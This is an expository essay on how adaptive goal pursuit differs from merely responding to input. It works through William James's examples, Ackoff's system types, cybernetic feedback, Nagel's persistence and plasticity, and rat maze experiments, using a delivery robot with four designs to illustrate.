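# Adaptive Goal Pursuit: Reaching Self-Set Goals Under Obstruction, and How This Differs from Merely Responding

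## Goals, obstacles and feedback: the ideas needed

A system pursues a goal adaptively when it keeps the goal after its usual way of reaching it fails, and learns another way. A responsive system varies its behaviour with its input, but its rule for turning input into behaviour does not improve with experience. A motion-sensitive light switch, for example, responds to movement in the same way however long it has been in use. Psychologists, engineers, systems theorists and philosophers disagree about where the difference lies, mostly about how much learning adaptive goal pursuit requires and whether the system must have chosen the goal itself.

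The American psychologist William James (1918) gave an early and still useful account of goal pursuit in *The Principles of Psychology*, a textbook first published in 1890. He compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With nothing in the way, both move straight towards what attracts them. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it indefinitely and never pass round its edge. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds some other way round. Romeo's end is fixed and he can change his path without limit, whereas the filings follow a fixed path, and whether it reaches the end "depends on accidents".

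James adds another pair, which is a cleaner comparison because both members start in the same place and meet the same obstacle. Air bubbles blown into the bottom of a pail of water rise to the surface. Under an inverted jar full of water, they lodge against the glass and stay there, although a short descent to the rim would free them. A frog in the same position also swims straight up and is stopped by the glass, but it then explores until it gets down under the rim and out. The comparison depends on there being a way out, since a jar sealed at the rim would trap the frog too. An obstruction here means something that makes the usual means fail but leaves the goal reachable.

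The obstruction can also lie in the system itself. James reports that a headless frog with acid on its right knee will wipe it off with its right foot, and that if this foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. The physiologist Eduard Pflüger and the writer George Henry Lewes argued from such cases that the leg moves for the purpose of removing the acid. If the acid merely triggered a fixed movement of the right leg, the frog would wave the stump and nothing would make the left leg move. Their test is whether the animal still achieves the same useful result when it has to use a different means. James concedes that sometimes the frog does just wave the stump.

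James's criterion of mind was the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to reach them, but he cited these experiments without vouching for what others concluded from them. He had reason to be careful, because growth and digestion also produce useful results, and most people attribute those to automatic mechanism. Closing the eye against a cinder is as appropriate as running for a train, so an observer who sees only that an act is appropriate cannot tell a reflex from a voluntary act. Even the switch of legs is weaker evidence than it looks. If a spinal cord were wired to move the other leg whenever irritation outlasted the first movement, it would pass Pflüger's test without anyone needing to credit it with a purpose. James's contrast also doesn't require learning, so Romeo need not get over the wall any faster the next night.

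### Basic terms, with a thermostat as the example

The American systems theorist Russell Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, defined a *system* as a set of interrelated elements, each connected to every other directly or indirectly. Its *environment* is everything outside the set that can change the system's state by changing. In a heated house, the thermostat, boiler and radiators form a system, and the weather is part of its environment. The boundary depends partly on who draws it. An architect may treat the house and its heating as one system, while a mechanical engineer may treat the heating as the system and the house as its environment. Ackoff notes that the room's temperature can be counted as part of either the system or the environment.

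A *sensor* is a part whose state varies with some feature of the environment or of the system, like the thermometer inside a thermostat. The *set point* is the value the controller compares with the sensor's reading, say 20 °C. The *goal* is the state the behaviour aims at, here a room at about that temperature. The *means* are the actions or routes the system uses to reach the goal. The thermostat has only one means, running the boiler.

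"Goal" needs more care than the other terms because people readily attribute their own goals to their tools. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a paper that helped to found cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), defined a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism has a goal by this definition, but a gun has none of its own, since its owner can just as well fire it at random. A clock has no goal either, because its movement doesn't lead to a final condition, even though somebody built it for a purpose and it runs in an orderly way.

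"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. It admits that this definition is vague but defends the concept by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water to drink selects that purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. James drew the same distinction between an end and the path to it, and here it applies within a single arm movement.

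*Feedback*, in the broad engineering sense, means that some of a system's output returns to it as input. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for negative feedback, in which the margin of error between the present state and the goal controls the behaviour. For the thermostat the error is

$$e = T_{\text{set}} - T_{\text{measured}}$$

and the boiler goes on when $e$ rises above some small margin and off when it falls as far below zero. With a set point of 20 °C and a margin of half a degree, the boiler starts at 19.5 °C and stops at 20.5 °C.

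This kind of feedback can fail through overcorrection. A machine steering towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly in the other direction, and swing wider each time until it misses the light altogether. The 1943 paper compares this with patients with a damaged cerebellum, who spill a glass of water as it nears the mouth because the hand swings further with every correction. Some quick movements use no feedback once they have begun. A snake striking at a frog, for example, gets no new information about the frog in time to alter the strike.

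Even feedback that works correctly does not give a system new ways to reach its goal. If the boiler runs out of oil, the room cools, the error grows, and the thermostat keeps signalling the boiler to turn on. It reads the temperature accurately and corrects in the right direction, but it can only switch the boiler on or off.

The last two terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. A *policy* is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The thermostat's policy is to turn the boiler on below the range, turn it off above the range, and otherwise change nothing. A *reward* is a number that the learning agent receives after each step and learns to accumulate. An ordinary thermostat receives no reward. An engineer could replace it with a learning controller and, without fixing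 the controller's policy, give it a reward of −1 for every minute the room spends outside the range. The controller would then change its policy to reduce these penalties.

### Five conditions

Several differences separate a thermostat from a person looking for a way round a wall, and writers on goal-directed behaviour treat different ones as decisive. Five of them matter most:

1. The goal persists. After a disturbance or a failed attempt, the system returns to the same goal.
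2. The means change under obstruction. When the usual route fails and another exists, the system takes the other.
3. The system learns the change from consequences. What its earlier actions brought about is the reason it now acts differently, and it keeps the benefit for later occasions.
4. The sensors do not fix the goal. The goal concerns how things stand in the world, so a misleading reading does not satisfy it. (A thermostat fails here: hold a candle under it and the boiler shuts down in a cold room.)
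5. The system set the goal. It selected or generated the goal itself, where a thermostat gets its set point from whoever turns the dial.

Different authors require different subsets of these ideas. Rosenblueth and colleagues require a goal and signals from it that correct the behaviour. Their torpedo learns nothing and did not choose its target. They expected learning and memory to be "quite rudimentary" in any robot an engineer of 1943 could build, and they did not require either for purpose. James requires a persisting end and a choice of means. Ackoff's classification has several lower grades and reserves "purposeful" for systems that select their ends as well as their means. A homing torpedo is therefore purposeful by the 1943 definition but not by Ackoff's 1971 definition, so part of the disagreement is only about how to use the word.

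In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent, with no single threshold: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A light switch with one wired-in response has almost none of these capacities. A robotic vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room has some of them to a small extent. Chai and Railton define learning as detecting a mismatch between what the system expected and what happened, and revising the expectation, which is close to the condition about consequences in the list above.

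Chai and Railton are less strict than Ackoff about self-set goals. People still specify most of the goals of present AI systems, as when a passenger gives a driverless car its destination, and the systems work out sub-goals and plans for themselves. Chai and Railton regard this as a fact about current systems and not as part of the idea of agency, since humans and other natural agents also form and revise their end goals. But they still allow a system whose goal came from outside to count as an agent. None of these authors requires all five conditions together.

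### Four robots and a locked door

An example makes the conditions easier to tell apart. A delivery robot has to bring a parcel to a room at the end of a corridor. The room contains a radio beacon, and the robot has always entered by the same door. One morning that door is locked, but the robot can still achieve its goal by entering through a kitchen.

**Version A** steers towards the beacon. Its receiver measures the angle between the robot's heading and the source of the signal, and its wheels turn to reduce that angle, as in the light-following machine in the 1943 paper. If A is shoved sideways, it comes back on course, so it does show persistence. At the locked door, the angle is zero. Since A measures no other error, it corrects nothing, and its motors push it against the door until the battery is flat. A finer receiver or faster steering would point it at the beacon more accurately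 but leave it stuck, so it is no closer to behaving like Romeo than the filings were.

**Version B** has a built-in detour rule: if the door does not open, back up, turn right, and follow the wall to the next opening. Ackoff describes a similar electronic maze-solving rat, which turns right when it runs into a wall, tries the opposite direction if it is blocked again, and returns the way it came if that fails too. B finds the kitchen and delivers the parcel within minutes, but it gets no better at the job over a week. Every morning it drives to the locked door, tries it, backs up and turns right. If someone locks the kitchen as well, B gets through only if the designer's rule happens to cover that case. The designer worked out in advance how B's means change under obstruction, though an observer who watched only one trip might well take B for Romeo.

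**Version C** learns which routes work. Suppose it stores the number of deliveries from the last ten attempts on each route, and always takes the route with the highest number. The usual door starts at ten and the kitchen at seven, because trolleys sometimes block the kitchen. Each failure at the locked door lowers the door's number by one. After the fourth failure it is six, so C goes through the kitchen. The next morning C goes to the kitchen directly.

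On the first day, C does worse than B, because B needed only one failure and C needed four. A good built-in rule will usually beat learning in the situations its designer foresaw, so C's advantage lies in unforeseen ones. Even there, this simple version may keep using the kitchen long after someone has unlocked the door, because nothing makes it recheck the door while the kitchen has the better record. A practical C would have to test its other routes occasionally.

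**Version D** does what C does, but before finding a route it goes through the post room and chooses a parcel and a recipient. Whether D has set its own goal depends on how it chooses. If it follows a coded rule to deliver the heaviest parcel first, it is fair to say that the programmer set the goal indirectly. Choosing a goal is also a separate ability from finding new means. If Version A were given D's parcel-choosing program, it would choose its own parcel but still push at a locked door.

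The condition about sensors applies to all four versions, because it concerns what the robot counts as a delivery. Suppose C records a success whenever the beacon's signal reaches full strength. If someone moves the beacon into the corridor, C will stop there, put the parcel on the floor and record a success, and its learning will then make it more reliable at reaching the wrong place. If C also checked its position on a map and waited for the recipient to confirm, it would be less likely to make this mistake, though each of those checks also depends on a sensor.

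## Reacting, responding and adapting

A system is adaptive by one established definition if it makes up for a disturbance, and by another if experience makes it better at reaching its goals. An ordinary thermostat is adaptive only in the first sense. So is Version B of the delivery robot, which follows its built-in detour every morning and never gets better at it. "Responsive" is just as ambiguous, since some authors use it for a system with a choice of actions and others for one that waits until somebody prompts it.

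### What brings a change about

Ackoff classifies changes in a system by what causes them. A *reaction* is a change that another event, inside the system or in its environment, is enough to cause. A motor reacts when an operator flips its switch. The event need not be necessary, since a drug can be enough to put someone to sleep, but people also fall asleep without one. A *response* needs a triggering event, but that event alone is not enough to cause it. Someone who turns on a lamp at dusk responds to the darkness, but could have gone on sitting in it. The lamp can only react to its switch. An *act* is caused by changes inside the system, and no event in the environment is necessary or sufficient for it. Ackoff includes much of human behaviour in this category, along with changes of state that a computer makes because of its own program.

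He then classifies whole systems by two things: what settles their behaviour, and what settles the outcome of that behaviour.

| Type of system | Behaviour | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-maintaining | Varies, but the triggering event determines it | Fixed | Heating system |
| Goal-seeking | Varies, and the system chooses it | Fixed | Electronic maze rat |
| Multi-goal-seeking and purposive | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, but the starting state or event determines it | Game-playing computer |
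| Purposeful | Varies, and the system chooses it | Varies, and the system chooses it | Human being |

The heating system reacts to each event in exactly one way, and its different reactions all lead to the same temperature. The maze rat can do more than one thing about the same event, since it can turn either way at a wall. A computer that plays both draughts and noughts and crosses chooses its moves, but an outside instruction usually determines which game it plays. Ackoff calls such a system multi-goal-seeking, and also *purposive* because its different goals have winning in common. Human beings are in the last row because they can change their goals even while conditions stay the same.

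The rat "chooses" its turns only in a weak sense, since they follow a fixed program and anyone who knew which turns it had just tried could predict the next one. The turns count as responses because they depend on the rat's record of its last attempts as well as on hitting the wall. Ackoff also describes a goal-seeking system made of two parts that only react. One part closes the windows when the room gets cold. If the room is still cold a short time later, the other part turns on the furnace. Neither part has any alternatives, but together they try one means and then another. A system can therefore move from the first row of the table to the second without learning anything.

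Ackoff calls the thermostat reactive and the maze rat responsive. If "responsive" instead means that a system's rule does not improve with experience, then the thermostat is responsive, and so is the rat unless it remembers the way out for its next run.

### Adapting without learning

Ackoff's definitions of adapting and learning both depend on *efficiency*. Suppose a system chooses course of action $i$ with probability $P_i$, and that this course produces the desired outcome with probability $E_i$. Its efficiency is then

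$$\sum_i P_i E_i,$$

which is its overall chance of success. A system is adaptive if, when a change in itself or its environment lowers its efficiency, it changes something so as to win at least part of it back. Learning is an increase in efficiency under *unchanging* conditions, like the improvement of someone who practises shooting at a target.

The delivery robot's usual door always works, and the kitchen route works seven times in ten. A robot that picks between them at random has an efficiency of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If it comes to use the door nine times in ten, its efficiency rises to 0.97. Nothing in the building has changed, so the robot has learned. If someone then locks the door, its efficiency falls to 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. If the robot shifts to using the kitchen nine times in ten, its efficiency recovers to 0.63, and by Ackoff's definition it has adapted. The same shift also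 counts as learning if the comparison starts after the door is locked, since conditions are constant from then on. Ackoff also allows that a system can learn how to adapt, by getting better at keeping its efficiency up when the same kind of change recurs.

This explains how a thermostat can be adaptive but unable to learn. When a cold night lowers the room below its set temperature, the boiler warms it back up, which is enough for adaptation. But the thermostat has only one possible reaction to each event, so each $P_i$ is fixed at 0 or 1 and practice cannot change it. Ackoff concludes that learning requires memory and a choice among courses of action.

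Ackoff's standard for adaptation is low, but a system can still fail it. A thermostat adapts to cold weather but not to an empty oil tank, so calling a system adaptive requires saying which change it adapts to. A system can adapt by changing either its environment or itself. Someone in a hot room can turn on the air conditioner, which changes the environment, or walk to a cooler room, which Ackoff treats as changing oneself. Someone with chills can turn up the heating or take medicine. None of these four adaptations requires the person to learn anything new.

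### Prediction is not learning either

The 1943 classification by Rosenblueth and colleagues makes finer distinctions than Ackoff's in one respect but doesn't include learning. It separates active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for its own output, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. Purposeful behaviour either uses signals from the goal to correct itself along the way or, like the snake's strike, uses none once it has begun. Behaviour that uses this feedback is either non-predictive, as when an amoeba follows the source it reacts to, or predictive, as when a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be.

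The cat makes a first-order prediction, because it has to foresee only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

A machine that led its target perfectly, in the same way on its first chase and its thousandth, would rank high in this classification without having learned anything. The three authors studied only the relation between an object's input and output, ignoring its internal structure. They could still have included learning, because an observer can detect it from outside by comparing how a system handles the same input early and late. They acknowledged that they had chosen the features that interested them and that many other divisions were possible.

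### Getting better with experience

By the 1990s, researchers who built robots and software agents were including improvement in the definition of *adaptive*. *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994), a survey of this work, defines an agent as a system that tries to fulfil a set of goals in a complex, changing environment. An agent is *autonomous* if it decides for itself how to turn sensor data into motor commands that serve its goals. It is *adaptive* if it gets better at achieving those goals with experience, which an ordinary thermostat does not.

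However, Maes does not keep to it strictly. She describes a continuum from flexible adjustment to small, short-term changes up to lasting improvements in behaviour, and the lower end is close to Ackoff's sense. One of her examples is a scheduling system in which computers bid for one another's jobs by estimating how soon they could finish them. If a user withdraws a machine, the others take over its share of the work. Maes writes that the whole system adapts smoothly, although the bidding procedure does not change. Another example, a software assistant, does learn. It keeps track of the situations in which its user prints a document and offers to print when a similar situation comes up, so its offers change with the user's habits.

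Her survey distinguishes two engineering problems. *Action selection* is deciding what to do next, given several goals and the sensor readings. *Learning from experience* is improving those decisions over time. Most designs of the period addressed one and treated the other crudely or left it out. Maes's office-surveillance robot, for example, runs separate modules for avoiding obstacles, going through doors and following walls, and gives obstacle avoidance priority over the other two. Its behavior can look sensible to an observer even though it does not learn.

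An agent can also meet Maes's definition without being able to change its goals. She notes that many agents do not explicitly represent goals. Their designers built them so that their behaviour tends towards certain results, and only reprogramming can change those results.

In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) contrasts reactive agents, which act differently on different observations, with adaptive agents, which act differently on the *same* observation after learning. One test is to return a system to a situation it has met before and see whether it now acts differently. But a different action does not always show learning. The maze rat turns right at the first wall and left at the next, so it responds differently to the same bump without having learned anything. Ferreira excludes such cases by requiring a different choice for the same inputs, which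 include what the system has in memory as well as what it observes. The rat always makes the same move when its recent turns are held constant, so it does not count as adaptive.

Authors also disagree about when the improvement has to happen. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), a proposal for evaluating agents built on language models, uses "adaptive interaction" only for revising a strategy within a single session. An agent qualifies if, after a call to a software tool fails, it works out what kind of error occurred and switches strategy instead of repeating the call. A robot that improved its route only by reviewing its failed deliveries each night would be adaptive for Maes but not under this definition, because its learning happens between sessions.

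The meaning of "responsive" varies at least as much. Pacenza (2019), in *Reasoning in Highly Reactive Environments*, uses it for an agent that can react repeatedly and in a reasonable time. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) uses "Responsive" as the name of the lowest of its five levels, where a system produces output only when a user prompts it. Adapting to context or to the history of an interaction appears at the third level, which is called "Contextual". None of these authors uses "responsive" and "adaptive" as the names of two levels on one scale.

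Reacting, responding and adapting don't fit well on a single ladder. Chai and Railton describe purely reactive agents as responding in fixed ways to predetermined conditions, which is close to the idea of a responsive system, but they treat learning as one dimension among several rather than the next rung. The cat-like machine that predicts very well but doesn't learn would be hard to place on a ladder, as would a simple program that learns from every failure but can't plan two steps ahead.

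### The contrast in symbols

The simplest responsive system follows a fixed rule from observation to action:

$$a_t = f(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the system observes at time $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, calls this kind of agent *memoryless*, because its action depends only on the latest observation.

Even a thermostat usually needs slightly more than this. With a set point of 20 °C and a margin of half a degree, the boiler may be either on or off when the room is at exactly 20 °C, depending on which limit the temperature reached last. So the rule needs a memory $m_t$, which a second fixed rule keeps up to date:

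$$a_t = f(o_t, m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = g(m_t, o_t, a_t)$$

For the thermostat, $m_t$ is a single bit that records whether the boiler is running, and for the maze rat it is a short list of recent turns. Both $f$ and $g$ stay the same however long the system runs, so memory alone does not make a system adaptive in the learning sense.

An adaptive system has a rule with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and the results of its actions change them:

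$$a_t = f_{\theta_t}(o_t, m_t), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, o_t, a_t, r_t)$$

The new term $r_t$ is the outcome of the action, and $U$ is the procedure that updates the parameters. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (2025) describes the same division as three components: a performance element that selects actions, a critic that gives feedback on how well they went, and a learning element that uses this feedback to modify the performance element.

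Version C of the delivery robot is a simple example. Its $\theta$ is the pair of success counts it keeps for the two routes. After four failures at the locked door change $\theta$ from (10, 7) to (6, 7), C goes to the kitchen. At the start of the trip it observes the same thing as a week earlier, a parcel on board and a corridor ahead, but it acts differently. $\theta$ does not have to be the weights of a neural network. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of methods for improving AI agents, the adjustable part can be the templates for an agent's written instructions.

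The equations still lack a direction, since $U$ could be any procedure at all. Ackoff's efficiency can supply one if the probabilities of the different actions depend on $\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_i P_i(\theta)\,E_i$$

For the system to be adaptive, its updates must tend to raise $J$. With the door locked, C's old parameters give $J = 0$ and its new ones give $J = 0.7$. Both calculations use the same definition of a successful delivery, so C has changed its means but kept its goal. One could also treat C's two numbers as memory and call the whole program a fixed rule, so the contrast depends partly on how one describes the system.

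### Why change alone is not adaptation

Wear also changes how a machine behaves. Suppose a spring in the thermostat weakens over the years until the boiler comes on at 17 °C instead of 19.5 °C. At 18 °C the thermostat used to start the boiler, and now it doesn't. Its response to the same observation has changed, and so has one of its parameters, but nobody would say that it has adapted. Ferreira calls such undirected change *drift*. For him, a change is adaptive only if it is driven by outcomes or corrections and directed towards what the agent is committed to.

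Both parts of that requirement are necessary. Wear sometimes improves a machine. A thermostat's stiff new switch may loosen with use, for example, so that the thermostat holds the temperature more closely. A loose reading of "improves with experience" would include this change. But the switch would have loosened by the same amount if every movement had made the room colder, so the results of the thermostat's behaviour had no influence on the change. In Version C, the results did have an influence. If the first trips had succeeded, the door's number would have stayed at ten and C would have kept using the door.

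The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a programmer makes a sign error, so that each failure adds one to a route's number. The consequences of C's actions now drive every update, but the updates are useless. The locked door's number rises from 10 to 11 to 12, and C returns to it more persistently than before.

It can be hard to tell from the success rate alone whether a change was an improvement, because the world may change at the same time. A thermostat with a weakened spring will keep the room comfortable more often in a mild winter than it did when new in a harsh one. C may switch to the kitchen an hour before someone unlocks the door, and once the door is unlocked, its new habit is worse than its old one. A fair comparison tests the old rule and the new rule under the same conditions. By that standard, C's switch was an improvement when C made it, while the thermostat did better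 only because the winter was milder.

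## Reaching the same goal by another route: persistence and plasticity

An observer who cannot look inside a machine can still push it off course, block its way or move its target, and watch whether it reaches the same end. Around the middle of the twentieth century, several philosophers of science tried to define goal-directedness by the results of such tests. They required both *persistence*, which is returning to the course towards a goal after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, which is being able to reach the same goal from different starting points or by different means. Neither requires learning, so Version B of the delivery robot, with its built-in detour, can have both.

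### The behavioural account

Gerd Sommerhoff gave an account of this kind in *Analytical Biology* (1950), as did Richard Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). Ernest Nagel gave the most detailed one in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in lectures in 1977. They hoped to find one definition that covered both homing missiles and living bodies without attributing thoughts to either. Tugby points out in *Teleology* that an observer can test for persistence and plasticity while knowing little about the mechanism.

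Writers differ on which abilities count as persistence and which as plasticity. Braithwaite counts different surroundings, as well as different positions, as different starting points. Nagel counts finding a way round a blocked path as part of persistence, while other writers count it as plasticity. These differences matter for Version A of the robot, which can start from many places but has only one means of reaching its goal.

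Nagel's formal definition starts with a system $S$, a goal state $G$, and the parts of $S$ whose states affect whether it is in $G$. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take $S$ out of $G$ if the other parts stayed as they were. $S$ is goal-directed if the other parts then change so that $S$ stays in $G$ or heads back to it. Nagel's example is the water content of human blood, which the body keeps at about 90 per cent. In a simplified version, the muscles release water into the blood at a rate $w_{\text{in}}$, the kidneys remove it at a rate $w_{\text{out}}$, and the concentration holds steady when

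$$w_{\text{in}} = w_{\text{out}}.$$

Suppose both rates are 5 units an hour and the muscles' rate rises to 7. If the kidneys' rate stays at 5, the blood gets steadily more dilute. In a healthy body, the kidneys' rate rises above 7 until the surplus is cleared, then settles at 7. If the kidneys can sustain any rate from 2 to 9, the system can compensate only for muscle rates in that range. Nagel accepted that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and a system is more goal-directed if it can compensate for a wider range of variations.

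The biologist Ernst Mayr preferred to define goal-directed processes by their cause, an inherited program that guides them to an end point. Nagel objected that such a program also controls the knee-jerk reflex. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) reports that Nagel did not count the reflex as goal-directed because it lacks persistence.

### Marbles, pendulums and independent variables

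A marble in a bowl is a problem for this definition. If it is pushed up any side, it rolls back and eventually comes to rest at the bottom. A pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind also settles back to its lowest point. Both reach one final state from many starting points and after many disturbances, yet few people would say that either has a goal. Nagel agreed, because he thought the term "goal-directed" would be superfluous if it applied to almost every process that restores a balance.

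He therefore added a requirement that he took from Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the system must be independent, or "orthogonal": at any given moment, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others. For a marble a small distance $x$ from the centre of a bowl with radius of curvature $R$, the force pushing it back is approximately

$$F = -\frac{mg}{R}\,x,$$

where $m$ is the marble's mass and $g$ the strength of gravity. Once the displacement has a value, the laws of motion leave only one value for the force. The same formula covers a pendulum, with the length of the string in place of $R$. Neither system meets the requirement.

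Nagel contrasted them with the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, the governor's weighted arms swing outwards and reduce the flow of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the two vary together only because somebody has coupled them.

It is less clear which variables have to be independent. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tried several readings and found counterexamples to each. If any two independent variables are enough, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because the temperature changes the band's length and does not depend on gravity. Most real pendulums would count too, since things like air resistance affect them. If there must be two independent *restoring* forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet still counts, because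 gravity and magnetism both restore it. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the concentration of the blood.

Another reading requires the restoring forces to be independent of the disturbing ones. That excludes nearly every working goal-directed system, because such systems match their response to the disturbance. Nagel's last version made an exception for any match that the system itself brings about, so the governor qualifies. Bedau replied that if the bowl's sides are broken, a push on the marble no longer produces a force towards the centre. The marble's recovery therefore depended on the bowl's structure, just as the engine's steady speed depended on the linkage.

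This seems to make Nagel's wording untenable, but the two systems still differ. The marble rolls back on energy from the push, whereas the governor uses a small movement of its arms to control the engine's steam supply. Rosenblueth and colleagues drew a similar distinction between passive and active behaviour in their 1943 paper. But Rosenblueth and Wiener did not use it to exclude simple devices from goal-directed systems. By 1950, as Tugby notes, they were content to call a magnetic compass goal-directed.

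Bedau's own solution is that goal-directed behaviour has to be good for something or someone. He imagines an animal that keeps its balance using an organ built like a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it would in a bowl on a kitchen table, but because its movement now benefits the animal, it is part of a goal-directed system. This may well explain why people talk of goals in one case and not in the other. But it doesn't help predict which obstructions a system can overcome, because the marble is equally unable to overcome them in both cases.

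One could also accept that the marble is very slightly goal-directed. It returns to the bottom from anywhere inside the bowl, but not from the table. A homing missile can still reach its target under a far wider range of changes.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, doubts that any purely behavioural definition can work. A robot pressing against a door might be aiming at the door or at the beacon behind it, and its behaviour doesn't settle which. People sometimes give up or change their minds after one failure, so persistence describes them poorly. A tadpole's growth into a frog has little in common with a salmon's journey home, so perhaps observers group them together only because both look like the work of someone with an aim. Okasha thinks the category could still be objective if its members share an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the behaviour.

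In his view, Nagel took it for granted that goal-directedness is an objective property. But Nagel was more cautious in a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes. There, Nagel recalled that people had once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed and stopped when physics improved. He called it an open question whether the current distinction always has an objective basis.

### Kinds of obstruction

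Whatever the right definition is, "the system overcomes obstructions" is too vague to be a test result, because different obstructions require different abilities. A system can be good at handling one kind and very bad at handling another.

A system facing a **blocked route** needs a second means of reaching its goal. Version A has none, and neither does a marble. If a ridge lies between the marble and the bottom of the bowl, the marble comes to rest against the ridge.

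A **broken limb or motor** is an obstruction inside the system. Nagel's definition allows for this, since a primary variation can occur in any part. If a robot normally pushes doors open with its arm and the arm fails, it could still push with its bumper. The failure tests whether the robot can pursue its goal only with that arm, as the amputation did for the headless frog and its leg.

A **shifted target** tests whether signals from the target still guide the system after it has set off. A homing missile turns when its target turns, but a snake can't change course in mid-strike. Passing this test isn't evidence that a system has a second way to reach its goal, since Version A would also follow a moving beacon around an open hall.

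The hardest case for a simple feedback system is a **changed effect of an action**. Let $e$ be the angle between Version A's heading and the beacon, and suppose A turns at a rate proportional to it:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -ke, \qquad e(t) = e_0 \exp(-kt).$$

With $k$ equal to 1 per second, an error of 10° shrinks to about 3.7° in one second. If a mechanic crosses the steering wires, so that an instruction to turn left turns the robot right, the sign in front of $k$ flips and the same error grows to about 27° in one second. A ends up driving directly away from the beacon, and stronger steering would only make it turn away faster.

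The psychologist Anthony Dickinson used a related change as one of his criteria for goal-directed action in animals. When an experimenter stops giving food for one action and starts giving it for another, the animal must be able to learn the change. Okasha considers this criterion too strict, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action causes which reward. This kind of test comes closer than the others to requiring learning, but an engineer who foresaw crossed wires could add a rule that reverses the steering whenever the error keeps growing.

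### Rats at a blocked path

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik designed a more probing version of the blocked-route test. In *"Insight" in Rats* (1930), they trained rats to reach a food box by three paths of different lengths. The shortest and middle paths shared the last stretch to the food, while the longest path reached it separately.

When the experimenters blocked the shortest path before the junction, the rats switched to the middle path, the shortest route still open. When they blocked the stretch that the shortest and middle paths shared, the rats tended to take the longest path. A rat that simply followed its order of preference would have tried the middle path next and met the same block.

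Version C of the delivery robot would fail this test. A failure on the shortest path would not lower its count for the middle path, so it would try the middle path next and fail again. To do what the rats did, it would need to store which stretches the routes share and apply one failure to every route that uses the blocked stretch. The rats had learned about the paths before the test, and the test provides evidence about how they had stored that knowledge.

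There are simpler explanations to exclude. If a rat can see the food box, or a landmark next to it, it may head for that without knowing how the paths connect. The shape of the maze may also steer the animal. Other psychologists soon took up the question, among them Keller and Hill in 1936 and Harsh and Kuo in 1937, and Kuo called his paper *Forced Movement or Insight?*

A later experiment, the "sunburst" maze that Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish described in 1946, has had a similar history. They blocked a path the rats had learned and offered them a fan of new ones, and the rats could take a shortcut towards the food. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, traced the follow-up studies in which other people tried the experiment, and knew of no psychology textbook that had ever mentioned them.

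### The wasp that repeats itself

The standard example of an animal without plasticity is the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away while she is inside, she pulls it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that philosophers and cognitive scientists often tell, she repeats this for as long as the experimenter keeps moving the cricket.

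In *The Sphex Story*, Fred Keijzer (2013) went back to the original observations. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported moving one wasp's cricket some forty times without getting her to change her routine. But he also described wasps from another colony that stopped making the inspection after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Later retellings left out this second observation.

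Even the wasp shows some persistence when her target shifts. She notices that the cricket has moved, finds it and brings it back, whereas the filings only press against the card. Her routine also works well when the experimenter does not interfere. Her fault is that she keeps repeating a step that has become useless, which is narrower than having no plasticity.

The more flexible wasps don't prove much either. They may have learned that another inspection was pointless, or they may have inherited a rule that suppresses inspection after a few in quick succession. Fabre's forty trials count against such a rule in one wasp, but the trials with the others were too few to distinguish the rule from learning.

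### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea has revived persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directedness and tried to explain where they come from. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea argue that a goal-directed thing is directed by a *field*, a larger physical structure that it moves within, such as the light around a sunflower or a chemical gradient around a cell.

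Babcock and McShea's main example is the dung beetle, which collects a ball of dung and leaves the pile in a straight line before another beetle can steal it. It keeps its course over stones and through grass, guided by the pattern of polarised light in the sky. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way. Because a beetle can check the sky again wherever it lands, it can recover its direction after a knock. Babcock and McShea argue that guidance from within would be fragile. A beetle following a fixed sequence of leg movements would stay off course after one knock, and one relying on a built-in map would be lost wherever the map didn't match the ground.

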